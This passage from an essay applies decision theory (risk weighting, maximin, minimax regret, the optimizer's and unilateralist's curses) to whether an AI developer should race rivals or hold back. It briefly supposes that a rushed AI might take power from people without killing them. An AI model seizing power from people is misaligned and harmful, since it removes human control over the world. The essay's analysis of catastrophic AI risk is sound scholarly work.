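Risk weighting and expected utility give different answers when the developer is more dangerous. If its own risk is 30%, the same as the rival's, racing has a higher expected utility than holding back, 0.585 to 0.574. Under risk weighting, racing scores 0.359 and holding back scores 0.393, so the developer should hold back. Its preference for its own win counts for less under risk weighting because the extra 0.2 it assigns to that win comes at the top of the ranking of outcomes.

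The break-even own risk falls from about 33% under expected utility to about 23% with r(p) = p², and to about 20% with r(p) = p³. More cautious power functions bring it closer to, but never below, 17.5%, the point at which racing stops reducing the chance of catastrophe. A developer that doesn't care who wins assigns only two levels of utility, so it always picks the option with the better chance of a safe win, and its threshold is 17.5% with or without risk weighting.

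Risk weighting offers much less protection against a developer that thinks its own future would be far better than the rival's. If v is 0.01, the break-even own risk is still about 84%, compared with 93% under expected utility. A developer with an own risk of 80% would race, raising the chance of catastrophe from 35% to 60%. Squaring cuts its 7.5% chance of a safe win to a weight of about 0.6%, but the developer considers its own future a hundred times as good as the rival's, which is enough to offset the cut. If it thought its own future 6,000 times as good, the break-even own risk would rise to about 93%, the same as under expected utility with v at 0.01.

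Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that in general a large enough prize can decide the choice as long as the risk function gives a tiny chance any weight. A function that rounded tiny chances down to zero would prevent this, but Baker notes that such rounding also has absurd results. It can treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom the same as a certain penny. A developer that wants to keep enormous prizes from deciding its choices would do better to cap its utilities, which it can do while also weighting for risk.

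### The sure-thing principle

Critics charge that risk weighting violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same result in some circumstance, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. The best-known test of the principle comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets it out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

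| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, and C to D. But tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C.

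An expected utility maximizer cannot choose both B and C, whatever utilities the prizes have, but risk weighting allows both choices. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, then with r(p) = p², B beats A by 1 to 0.990 and C beats D by 0.020 to 0.012.

Buchak denies that rationality requires the sure-thing principle. Her *Risk and Tradeoffs* treats decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns whether people's choices are consistent with their ends. On her view, someone can know exactly how much she values each prize and still have to decide how far to risk something worse for a chance of something better. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of her book, explains that expected utility depends only on the "local" properties of a gamble, such as one prize and its probability. Buchak's chooser also considers "global"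 properties, which depend on the whole spread of outcomes. For example, ticket 100 is the only way to miss out on a million dollars under gamble A but one of ninety losing tickets under C, which seems a good reason to mind it more under A.

Buchak's theory may not capture the Allais preferences. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that the theory properly applies to fully described outcomes, not simple cash prizes. They find that, on one natural way of describing the Allais gambles in full, her model is risk-seeking. Buchak offered two replies, and Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, raise technical and philosophical problems for both.

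The violation can also lead a developer to refuse useful information. Suppose its own risk is equally likely to be 10% or 24%, and a free test would reveal which. With r(p) = p², a developer that learned its risk was 24% would hold back, since that scores 0.400 and racing scores 0.395. Before the test, however, racing only if the risk is 10% scores 0.437, while racing regardless scores 0.439. Under this cautious rule, a developer that expected to act on the result should therefore refuse the test, even though refusing raises the chance of catastrophe from 27.2% to 28.5%.

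The philosopher Rachael Briggs raises an objection of this kind. Suppose somebody offers the developer a small payment to take the test. By the developer's own standards, taking the money and racing whatever the result would be better than refusing and racing. But a developer that knows it would act on the result still refuses. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replies that a resolute chooser can adopt the better plan and stick to it. Alternatively, if we treat a person's later self as somebody whose choices she can predict but not make, the better plan was never available to her. A company whose next chief executive would act on the test could actually be in that position. The resolute developer gets the payment, but only by ignoring a test result that would otherwise have persuaded it to hold back.

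### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

If some futures are worse than extinction, risk weighting can recommend something much more alarming than holding back. Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, and the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction and improve the future. If the donor does nothing, there are four possible futures:

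| Future | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Middling | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person. A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, while one to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. By expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is clearly best, adding about a billion units. But if the donor uses r(p) = p^1.5, or a higher power, the Quiet End Foundation comes first and the Happy Future Fund last. An exponent of 1.5 isn't extreme, since it would lead Sheila to accept 35 birds for certain in place of a 50% chance of 100.

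The result is surprising because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But raising the happy future's 1 in 100,000 chance to the power of 1.5 gives it a weight of only about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable future, at the bottom of the ranking, gets about 15 in 100 million.

The argument therefore needs the happy future to be very unlikely. If it had a 10% chance and the miserable future a 0.1% chance, the ratio would be the same, but their weights would be about 3% and 0.15%, and the same donor should support the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew finds that his result holds for any probability of extinction, but it wouldn't hold after this change. He is agnostic about what to conclude from the result, and doesn't tell anyone to hasten extinction. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the longtermists' view of value or their consequentialism,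 the view that only outcomes matter morally.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even someone desperate to avoid a long miserable future should usually look for a better way than extinction. Preventing permanent totalitarianism, for instance, could turn a miserable future into a happy one. They also doubt that humanity would ever agree to go extinct peacefully. Realistic ways to hasten extinction would include war or a rush toward advanced AI, and a rushed AI might take power from people without killing them. So Pettigrew's argument gives a developer no reason to build AI recklessly in the hope of a painless extinction.

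Their reply suggests that if racing makes the worst futures more likely, risk weighting can be a reason to hold back. Suppose that in the worked example, 1 percentage point of racing's 25% chance of catastrophe was the chance of a future scoring −5, and that holding back carried no chance of such a future. Expected utility would still favor racing, by 0.635 to 0.594, but risk weighting with r(p) = p² would favor holding back, by 0.416 to 0.387.

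Risk weighting doesn't always favor waiting, though. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so extinction, at 0, looks better. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for a technology with an even chance of letting it prevent the other planet's gamble too. Ending itself now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might prevent a gamble that itself scores below 0. Waiting scores lower because the added chance of an outcome worth 0 takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

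### Choosing on behalf of everyone

Pettigrew's second argument applies to people who don't mind risk. The leader of eight climbers, roped together so that if she falls they all fall, has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch without consulting the others. Five of the group would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them when the choice could do harm. Buchak has a stricter principle. She thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strong, since a few very cautious people could then veto every nuclear power station.

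A developer in the race is choosing for everyone on Earth, so on either principle its executives can't just rely on their own appetite for risk. Mogensen reports that Buchak roughly places the limit of reasonable caution at caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half. With a power function that fits this description, the break-even own risk is about 21%. A developer whose own risk was 25% would have to hold back, although it could race under expected utility. At 10% it could still race, even on behalf of very cautious people.

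Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we generally have to defer to other people's attitudes to risk, unless we are their legal proxies or elected representatives. They think a duty not to impose a significant risk of harm without consent would explain the climbing case more naturally. It would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. If there is such a duty, a developer can't satisfy it by using a more cautious formula, though nobody has consented to the rival's 30% risk either.

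Mogensen's objection concerns future generations. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the Allais preferences. We can give Ann gamble B and Bob gamble C, or Ann gamble A and Bob gamble D. Both prefer the first arrangement. But whichever ticket comes up, the pair receives the same two prizes under either arrangement, so a rule that applies risk weighting to total welfare, as Pettigrew's does, ranks the arrangements equally. Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at the gamble each person faces. We can't do this for people who exist in only some of the outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in the others.

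Pettigrew replies that a chooser must justify only the risk function to the people affected, not the choice itself. Mogensen answers that choosing the arrangement both people like less would still be disrespectful, and that this demand for respect can't come from a concern with good outcomes alone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that our choices affect which attitudes future people will have. Someone might have to choose between having a child now and having a different child later. The first child would face a gamble and grow up cautious, while the second would have a secure life and grow up wishing for more risk. Each child's attitude to risk would favor the other option.

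These are serious problems for anyone who claims to race, or to hold back, out of respect for future generations' attitudes to risk. But they are no reason for a developer to ignore the people alive today. Those people exist whichever developer wins, and they would all share the same fate in an extinction, so the gamble each of them faces is much like the gamble on the total.

### Aversion to doing harm oneself

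A person may fear a bad outcome for the world, or fear that her own actions will turn out useless or harmful. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* calls the first "avoiding the worst" risk aversion and the second "difference-making" risk aversion. The two can support opposite conclusions about whether to race.

To see this, treat holding back as the default and ask what difference racing makes. Assume that the two developers' AIs fail independently of each other, and that hurrying turns some safe wins into catastrophes. The worked example then gives:

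| What racing does | Probability | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents a catastrophe | 10.2% | +1 |
| Replaces the rival's safe win with the developer's | 23.8% | +0.2 |
| Changes nothing | 58.8% | 0 |
| Causes a catastrophe where the rival would have won safely | 6.7% | −0.8 |
| Causes a catastrophe where the developer would have won safely | 0.5% | −1 |

The differences average +0.091, which is racing's lead in expected utility. But applying r(p) = p² to the differences gives −0.082, so a developer that is averse to making things worse holds back. A developer that applies the same risk function to the state of the world races, because racing scores 0.486 and holding back scores 0.416. The first developer gives extra weight to the 7.2% chance that racing causes a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and too little to the 10.2% chance that it prevents one.

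*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this attitude isn't pure benevolence, since it can lead people to reject stochastically dominant options. Here, the developer rejects racing even though racing has a better chance of reaching every level of utility above catastrophe. The attitude can also defeat a group's shared aims. Suppose two donors can each either save two lives for certain while causing some small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. Each donor prefers the certain option, so together they save four lives and cause some harm, when they could have saved four lives without harm if both had gambled.

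The result also depends on which option counts as making no difference. If the developer is already racing and treats that as the default, holding back is the choice that might cause a catastrophe, and the same calculation gives it a value of −0.264. A developer averse to making things worse can therefore favor whatever it is already doing. *Better difference-making views* suggests fixes, including dropping inaction as the privileged default and sorting each option's outcomes before comparing them. If sorting means comparing bad cases with bad cases and good with good, it would favor racing in the worked example, because racing is dominant.

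Some people care more about not directly causing a disaster than about the difference they make. Holding back cuts the chance that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe from 7.5% to 1%, but raises the total chance from 25% to 28%. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such a preference is always wrong, since morality may include more than benevolence, and many people believe that we shouldn't kill even to prevent more killing by others. But concern with one's own role can also be a reason to race. In one of their examples, Abdullah is better placed to save a drowning child, but Jacinta jumps into the pond before he can because she wants to be the rescuer. Similarly, a developer determined to be the one to make AI safe might race even against a safer rival.

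## Choosing by the worst case

Risk weighting requires probabilities, and a developer may not have any that it trusts. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. One is risk avoidance, the attitude behind Buchak's rule. Someone can be risk-avoidant even if she knows every probability exactly. The other is ambiguity aversion, which leads someone who can't assign sharp probabilities to decide as if the true ones were unfavorable.

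The simplest rule for someone in that position is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought this rule generally reasonable when the chooser has no probability distribution to start from.

John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. The worst position in a utilitarian society might be intolerable, while the worst under Rawls's own principles would be acceptable, and nobody could go back on the choice. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) point out in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that Rawls knew maximin was often irrational and designed this choice so that maximin would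 be rational there.

### Gardiner's three conditions

The precautionary principle says, roughly, that we should act against a serious threat before science has fully established it. Critics call it vacuous, extreme or irrational. Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, defends a core version that applies only where Rawls's conditions for maximin hold:

1. The chooser has no reliable information about probabilities.
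2. The chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser can't accept.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Option A will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and option B will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, B looks like the only sane choice. If you know that A will almost certainly bring the $100 and B will almost certainly bring the slap, A might be better.

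The race seems to meet the first condition, because the published estimates of the danger are personal judgments. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that number. Sunstein sees no better basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10% or 60%. But he also thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that people can often defend a range of probabilities even when they can't defend a single number.

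A developer can't claim complete ignorance of the probabilities and still use the argument for racing. That argument assumes the developer is safer than its rivals, which is a claim about probabilities, if only a comparative one.

The second condition is harder to judge. For climate change, Gardiner relies on estimates that stabilizing emissions would cost about 2% of world output, and quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that Americans paying this much would double their incomes by 2062 instead of 2060. Sunstein objects that getting rid of AI's worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. That is a strong objection to banning AI but a weaker one to a single developer holding back, since someone else can still make most of those gains. If v is 0.8, the developer values a rival's safe win four-fifths as much as its own. If v is 0.01, it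 cares about almost nothing except the gain from winning, and fails the condition completely.

A worse problem is that holding back doesn't guarantee any minimum. Rawls's cautious option had an acceptable worst case, but in the worked example holding back leaves a 28% chance of catastrophe. The third condition therefore doesn't separate the options, because both can lead to catastrophe, which is unacceptable.

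Steigleder and colleagues make a similar complaint about using Rawls's conditions for climate policy. The measures against warming may carry catastrophic risks of their own, they argue, and a country that cuts emissions alone may find that its polluting industries move to countries with laxer policies. The equivalent in the race is the rival who takes the place that a careful developer gave up. Gardiner's conditions would fit much better if all the developers were choosing together between racing and a halt that they could verify, and if the halt only postponed the benefits of AI. (Even then, people who would die during the wait might not agree that they were losing little.)

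None of this refutes Gardiner's principle. Gardiner notes that critics who think they have shown precaution is unreasonable have often shown only that the conditions for applying it weren't met.

### Why plain maximin gives no answer

Suppose the developer applies maximin anyway. The worst outcome of both racing and holding back is catastrophe, valued at 0, so maximin does not favor either option.

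Rawls's tie-breaker for comparing societies doesn't help here. If the worst-off people do equally well in both societies, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on up. Whether the developer races or holds back, the next-worst outcome is a safe win for the rival, at 0.8, and the best is a safe win for the developer, at 1. The two options differ only in the probabilities of the outcomes, which maximin ignores.

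The options would still tie even if the example changed a great deal. If the developer could negotiate an agreement that cut the chance of catastrophe from 28% to 1%, the agreement would still score 0 under maximin, because catastrophe would still be possible. An option can win under maximin only if it rules out the worst outcome. For a developer that considered a rival's tyranny worse than extinction, the option would have to rule out tyranny instead.

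### The lowest expected utility over a range

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is less drastic. They start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A is half red and half black, while the mix of red and black in urn B is unknown. People bet on the color of a ball drawn from either urn and win $100 if they are right. Many don't mind which color they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A.

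No single set of probabilities can explain this. Anyone who would rather bet on black from A than from B seems to think black has less than an even chance in B. By the same reasoning, they seem to think red has less than an even chance in B too, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people consider a set of probability distributions for urn B and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. For example, if urn B might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either color has at worst a 30% chance of winning, compared with 50% for urn A. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. It reduces to ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one distribution, and to maximin if the set contains every possible distribution, including the one that makes the worst outcome certain.

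They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms must choose this way. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good gambles is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's case, someone could toss a fair coin to decide which color to bet on from urn B, which would give her an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. An expected utility maximizer would see no benefit in tossing the coin.

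Now let the developer in the worked example admit that it doesn't know its own risk, and put it anywhere from 5% to 40%. The ranges here are as invented as the original numbers. The developer still puts the rival's risk at 30%. Both options look worst when its own risk is 40%:

- Racing: 0.5 × (1 − 0.45) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.535
- Holding back: 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) + 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.564

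So the developer should hold back. But it probably knows even less about its rival. If the rival's risk could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, both risks are at the top of their ranges in the worst case, and racing is better. The developer may also be unsure how much risk hurrying adds. If hurrying could add anywhere from 5 to 15 percentage points, holding back is better again.

| What the developer admits it doesn't know | Racing, lowest expected utility | Holding back, lowest expected utility | Better option |
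|---|---|---|---|
| Its own risk | 0.535 | 0.564 | Holding back |
| Its own risk and the rival's | 0.415 | 0.348 | Racing |
| Both risks and the danger from hurrying | 0.325 | 0.348 | Holding back |

The rule's recommendation reverses because each risk affects the two options unequally. Each extra percentage point of your own risk lowers the value of racing by 0.005 and of holding back by only 0.001, because a developer that holds back is seldom first. Each extra point of the rival's risk lowers the value of racing by 0.004 and of holding back by 0.0072. The danger from hurrying lowers only the value of racing. Pessimism about yourself therefore favors holding back, while pessimism about your rival favors racing, so the recommendation depends on which risks you are pessimistic about.

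This makes the rule easy to abuse. A developer that wants to race can admit its own failings and still justify racing by stressing how little anyone knows about its rivals. It may even be sincere. People inside a company can see its safety work but not much of a rival's, so their range for the rival's risk will naturally be wider. If the developer's own risk could be as high as 40% and hurrying adds 5 points, under this rule it should race if it can't rule out a risk above about 39% for the rival. A rival could remove this reason for racing against it by letting outsiders inspect its work and convincing them that its risk was lower than that.

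### Minimax regret

Another statistician, Leonard Savage, disliked the pessimism of looking only at worst cases and suggested comparing regrets instead. The regret of an option is how much worse it does than the best option would have done, given how things really are. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

When only the developer's own risk is uncertain, minimax regret favors racing, while maxmin expected utility favors holding back. Racing does worse than holding back by 0.029 if the risk is 40%, but better by 0.111 if it is 5%. The largest regret is therefore 0.029 for racing and 0.111 for holding back.

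Maxmin expected utility uses only the top of the range here, while minimax regret uses both ends. With two options whose scores change in a straight line as the risk changes, minimax regret gives the same recommendation as assuming the midpoint. The developer should act as if its own risk were 22.5%, which is below the 33% above which racing no longer maximizes expected utility, so it should race. If the range ran from 5% to 65%, the midpoint would be 35% and the developer should hold back. A developer could therefore change the recommendation by making the optimistic end of its range more optimistic, without learning anything about how bad things might be.

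The rule also favors racing in the other two cases in the table, with a largest regret of 0.093 against 0.207, and then 0.183 against 0.207. But these figures allow for some odd combinations. The regret of 0.093, for instance, arises if the developer's own risk is 40% and the rival's is 10%. If both risks depend mainly on how hard it is to make AI safe, they should rise and fall together. Suppose they move in step from 5% and 10% to 40% and 60%, with the hurry adding 5 points throughout. Racing then has the higher expected utility at every step, and there is no conflict for a special rule to settle. (That assumes, of course, that the developer is the safer one all the way along.)

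Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, regard choices of this kind, about which possibilities to include, as the part of a decision that takes intelligence. They ask whether AI will get better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data and don't discuss the race, but they explain well why anyone would want rules like these. They would first discard any option if another does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. Several rules for choosing among the remaining options are reasonable, they say, and none is best. Expected utility requires a probability for every state, and people who have no credible basis for one tend to supply it anyway. Manski, an econometrician, calls this "incredible certitude", or "dueling certitudes" when several people do it and disagree. The second term fairly describes many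 arguments about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

More data of the same kind doesn't always help. In one of Dominitz and Manski's two main examples, nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment she didn't get. Likewise, a developer that wins the race will never find out how safe its rival's AI would have been.

Dominitz and Manski call the opposite mistake nihilism, which means ignoring credible information. A developer that sets every range at 0% to 100% makes this mistake, while one that sets the ranges too narrowly returns to false certainty. Dominitz and Manski admit that telling people to be "realistic" only moves the vagueness elsewhere. They also find minimax regret appealing because it measures how far an option might fall short of the best one. Using that measure when extinction is at stake is open to dispute, since the rule treats a missed benefit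 and an added danger alike if they are equal in utility.

### Dangers nobody has listed

All these rules compare possibilities that the developer has thought of. Many people worry that AI will go wrong in a way nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to include such surprises in the calculation.

Ordinary decision theory treats each state of the world as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, which expresses how far the chooser regards it as possible. They then add a "residual state" for everything not on the list. Degrees of membership don't have to add up to 1, so a chooser can start taking surprises seriously without lowering the degree of any other state.

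Nobody can say how well each option would do in the residual state, but the chooser may be able to put bounds on the difference. Suppose racing is better in the listed states, but holding back would be better in the residual state by at least a and at most b, where a isn't negative. Let m be the residual state's degree of membership. The precautionary principle then becomes a formal result:

- Under the version based on expected utility, the developer should hold back if m × a is greater than racing's lead in the listed states.
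- Under the version based on minimax regret, it should hold back if m × b is greater than the largest regret from holding back in the listed states.

When only the developer's own risk is uncertain, the largest regret from holding back was 0.111. If the listed states all have full membership, m is 0.2 and b is 0.6, then m × b is 0.12, which is more than 0.111, so the developer should hold back. The expected utility version has a stricter condition for holding back. With the original probabilities as the only listed state, racing leads by 0.091, so if m is still 0.2, a would have to be above 0.455 for this version to favor holding back. Even the mildest surprise would have to make racing far worse than holding back. If a is lower and b is still 0.6, this version doesn't rank the two options.

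Dominitz and Manski also tried a version of maximin, with less success. Their version multiplies the utility of each state by its degree of membership, so an impossible state, which has a membership of zero, scores zero. If all the other scores are positive, the impossible state becomes the worst case for every option, and all the options tie.

The precautionary result depends on the assumption that surprises count against one option and not the other. This is plausible in the climate example, where fast emissions cuts are the safe option and slow cuts could bring nasty surprises. In the race, if the developer holds back, a rival will probably build similar technology, with surprises of its own. If a surprise could favor racing by 0.6 as easily as it could favor holding back by 0.6, both options have a largest regret of 0.12 and the rule ranks them equally. The rule favors caution only if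 the developer has some reason to think that hurrying makes surprises worse. Such reasons exist, for example having less time to study each system before building the next, but they are not part of the formula.

### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known attack on maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1975). In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, he imagines that you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, which is worse than being bored and badly paid, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however wonderful the Chicago job. He adds that anyone who consistently followed the rule could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

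Harsanyi argues that maximin lets the worst outcome determine the choice, however unlikely that outcome is. He also denies that the rule avoids probabilities, because someone who follows it acts as if the worst outcome had a probability close to 1. She bears the consequences of that estimate even if she never made it consciously.

The usual reply is that nobody should use maximin to decide whether to fly to Chicago. Airlines have long safety records, so the first of Gardiner's conditions fails, and the traveler badly wants the better job, so the second fails too. Gardiner also restricts the rule to realistic threats. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to accept that restriction.

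In reply, Harsanyi concedes that maximin gives reasonable advice in Rawls's special cases, but only because the option it picks there has the highest expected utility available, or close to it. Where the two rules differ substantially, he thinks expected utility is always the sensible one, which would make maximin either redundant or wrong. Sunstein considers the related objection that the restricted rule is trivial, since people hardly need a theory to justify paying a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe.

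Maximin isn't quite redundant, because expected utility can't recommend anything until someone supplies the probabilities. Harsanyi thinks we always supply them. If someone has to choose between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, her choice reveals whether she thinks the candidate has at least an even chance. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make. That doesn't mean the dogs, or people, have good grounds for those probabilities.

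Sunstein advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much we would lose by avoiding it. People can often give rough answers to both questions without probabilities. He warns against applying maximin to every danger that might be catastrophic, because a society that spent enough to eliminate even one or two of them might have nothing left to spend on serious harms that were almost certain to happen.

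Harsanyi's objection is weaker for the AI race than for air travel, since few people who have looked into it would call an AI catastrophe as unlikely as a plane crash. But a milder version applies to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Under that rule, if the rival's risk is fixed at 30%, a developer should race if the top of the range for its own risk is 32% and hold back if it is 34%, no matter how plausible it considers the 34% figure.

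## Testing the decision against error about one's own safety

A developer that uses a range of estimates for its own risk accounts for its ignorance but does not correct for bias. Several factors push a developer deciding whether to race to overestimate its safety relative to its rivals, and some of them apply even if it is sincere and calculates correctly.

### Self-serving judgment

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic as a researcher in October 2024 and came to lead one of its research infrastructure teams. He quit about two years after joining, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, accepts that Anthropic's leaders sincerely care about the world, but worries about how the argument for racing affects people who rely on it. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying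 that it can't trust others to lead. This gives the company a reason to go on thinking badly of its competitors, because its own speed would be harder to defend if it thought better of them.

Zarkesh believes the same thing happens to individuals. Someone who took a job out of altruism finds it very uncomfortable to consider that the job may be doing harm, and colleagues who share that discomfort will have trouble noticing any harm. He writes that he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

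In the worked example, this pressure mainly affects the estimate of y, the rival's risk. Suppose the developer is right that its own risk is 10%, but the rival's is 20%, not the estimated 30%. Holding back then carries a 19% chance of catastrophe, and racing carries a 20% chance. The developer would slightly increase the danger by racing to reduce it, even though it had estimated its own risk correctly.

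Amodei gave Anthropic's side of the argument a month before the letter appeared, when he answered a similar critic, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei lists decisions in which he says the company gave up money or political favor for safety, including supporting a California AI law when regulation was unpopular, filtering its models heavily for biological dangers, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He concedes that some of the actions Calvin criticized were mistakes but stands by the company's record as a whole.

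Sacrifices like these are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, which Zarkesh doesn't dispute. He credits the company with several himself, including a delay to its next large training run. But a sincere company can still overestimate how dangerous its rivals are. The list is better evidence about x, since a company that forgoes revenue for safety is probably somewhat safer than it would otherwise be.

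Zarkesh isn't a disinterested judge either, since someone who has given up a job at Anthropic has a motive to conclude that leaving was right. Such a motive makes a belief weaker evidence. If people at Anthropic would distrust OpenAI whether or not OpenAI deserved it, an outsider learns little about OpenAI from their distrust. Anthropic's rivals may still be as careless as it fears, because having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false.

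### The most optimistic of five laboratories

Now suppose that the estimates are unbiased. Five laboratories each carry a true risk of 30%, and each estimates its own risk with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between 20% and 40%. The lowest of the five will average about 18%, because the smallest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The laboratory with that estimate will think itself about 12 points safer than the others, although its true risk is the same. With ten laboratories, the lowest estimate would average about 15%.

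There is roughly a 43% chance that at least one of the five developers gets an estimate below 17.5%, low enough that even a developer that cares only about avoiding catastrophe would race. If that developer races, it raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 35%.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. Anyone who compares several options and picks the one with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the best-looking option is usually one whose error was favorable. A donor or government that backed whichever laboratory reported the lowest risk would face this problem directly, and the laboratory's own staff would face it less obviously. People tend to found or join a laboratory when they think it will be safer than the others, and those who think it will be dangerous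 stay away, so the people making the estimate have already been selected for believing the laboratory is safe.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic member thinks it is worthwhile, even when all members want what is best and most think the step is a bad idea. As the group grows, somebody is more likely to misjudge the step badly enough to take it. Speeding up an AI race is a step of this kind, since a company that speeds up can put pressure on all the others.

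One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to act as the typical member of the group would. The median of the five laboratories' estimates averages 30%, and at that level only the expected utility rule would still recommend racing. This remedy works best when a shared decision to abstain would prevent the step. In a race, deferring to its peers gives a developer a better estimate, but one of them may still go ahead.

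Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward the average, further when the estimates are noisier and less far when the options really differ more. Suppose laboratories' true risks average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. A laboratory that estimates its own risk at 18% should then move halfway to the average, to 24%. If the standard deviation of true risks is only 5 points, it should move four-fifths of the way, to about 28%. A developer that hasn't made such a correction has in effect assumed that luck played no part in its estimate.

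### When every developer thinks it is the safer one

OpenAI's founders thought Google couldn't be trusted to be first, and Anthropic's founders had lost confidence in OpenAI. If five developers each believe they are the safest, at most one of them is right. Before looking at further evidence, an observer should therefore give these beliefs an average probability of at most one in five.

Some developers may be safer than others, but a developer's feeling that it is the careful one is almost worthless as evidence, since careless developers have it too. A developer needs evidence that it would lack if it were careless. Its list of sacrifices might qualify, but only after it compares that list with the one its rival could draw up. Zarkesh offers an item for OpenAI's list. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Laboratories usually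 guard these figures closely, but OpenAI released them to help the industry agree on a way to pace development. Zarkesh calls the release "a true olive branch", while allowing that OpenAI may think a pacing rule based on that measure would suit it commercially.

Suppose two developers each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 30%. If neither has evidence that the other lacks, a neutral observer might average the estimates and put both at 20%. On that estimate, if either developer races, the chance of catastrophe rises from 20% to 25%, even though that developer would believe it was lowering the risk.

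A developer may have private evidence about its own safety from years of watching its safety team work, but its rival has the same sort of evidence about its own team. Each sees its own precautions firsthand and learns of the other's failures from the news, so two equally careful companies could easily and honestly form the same flattering opinion of themselves.

### How racing uses up the advantage

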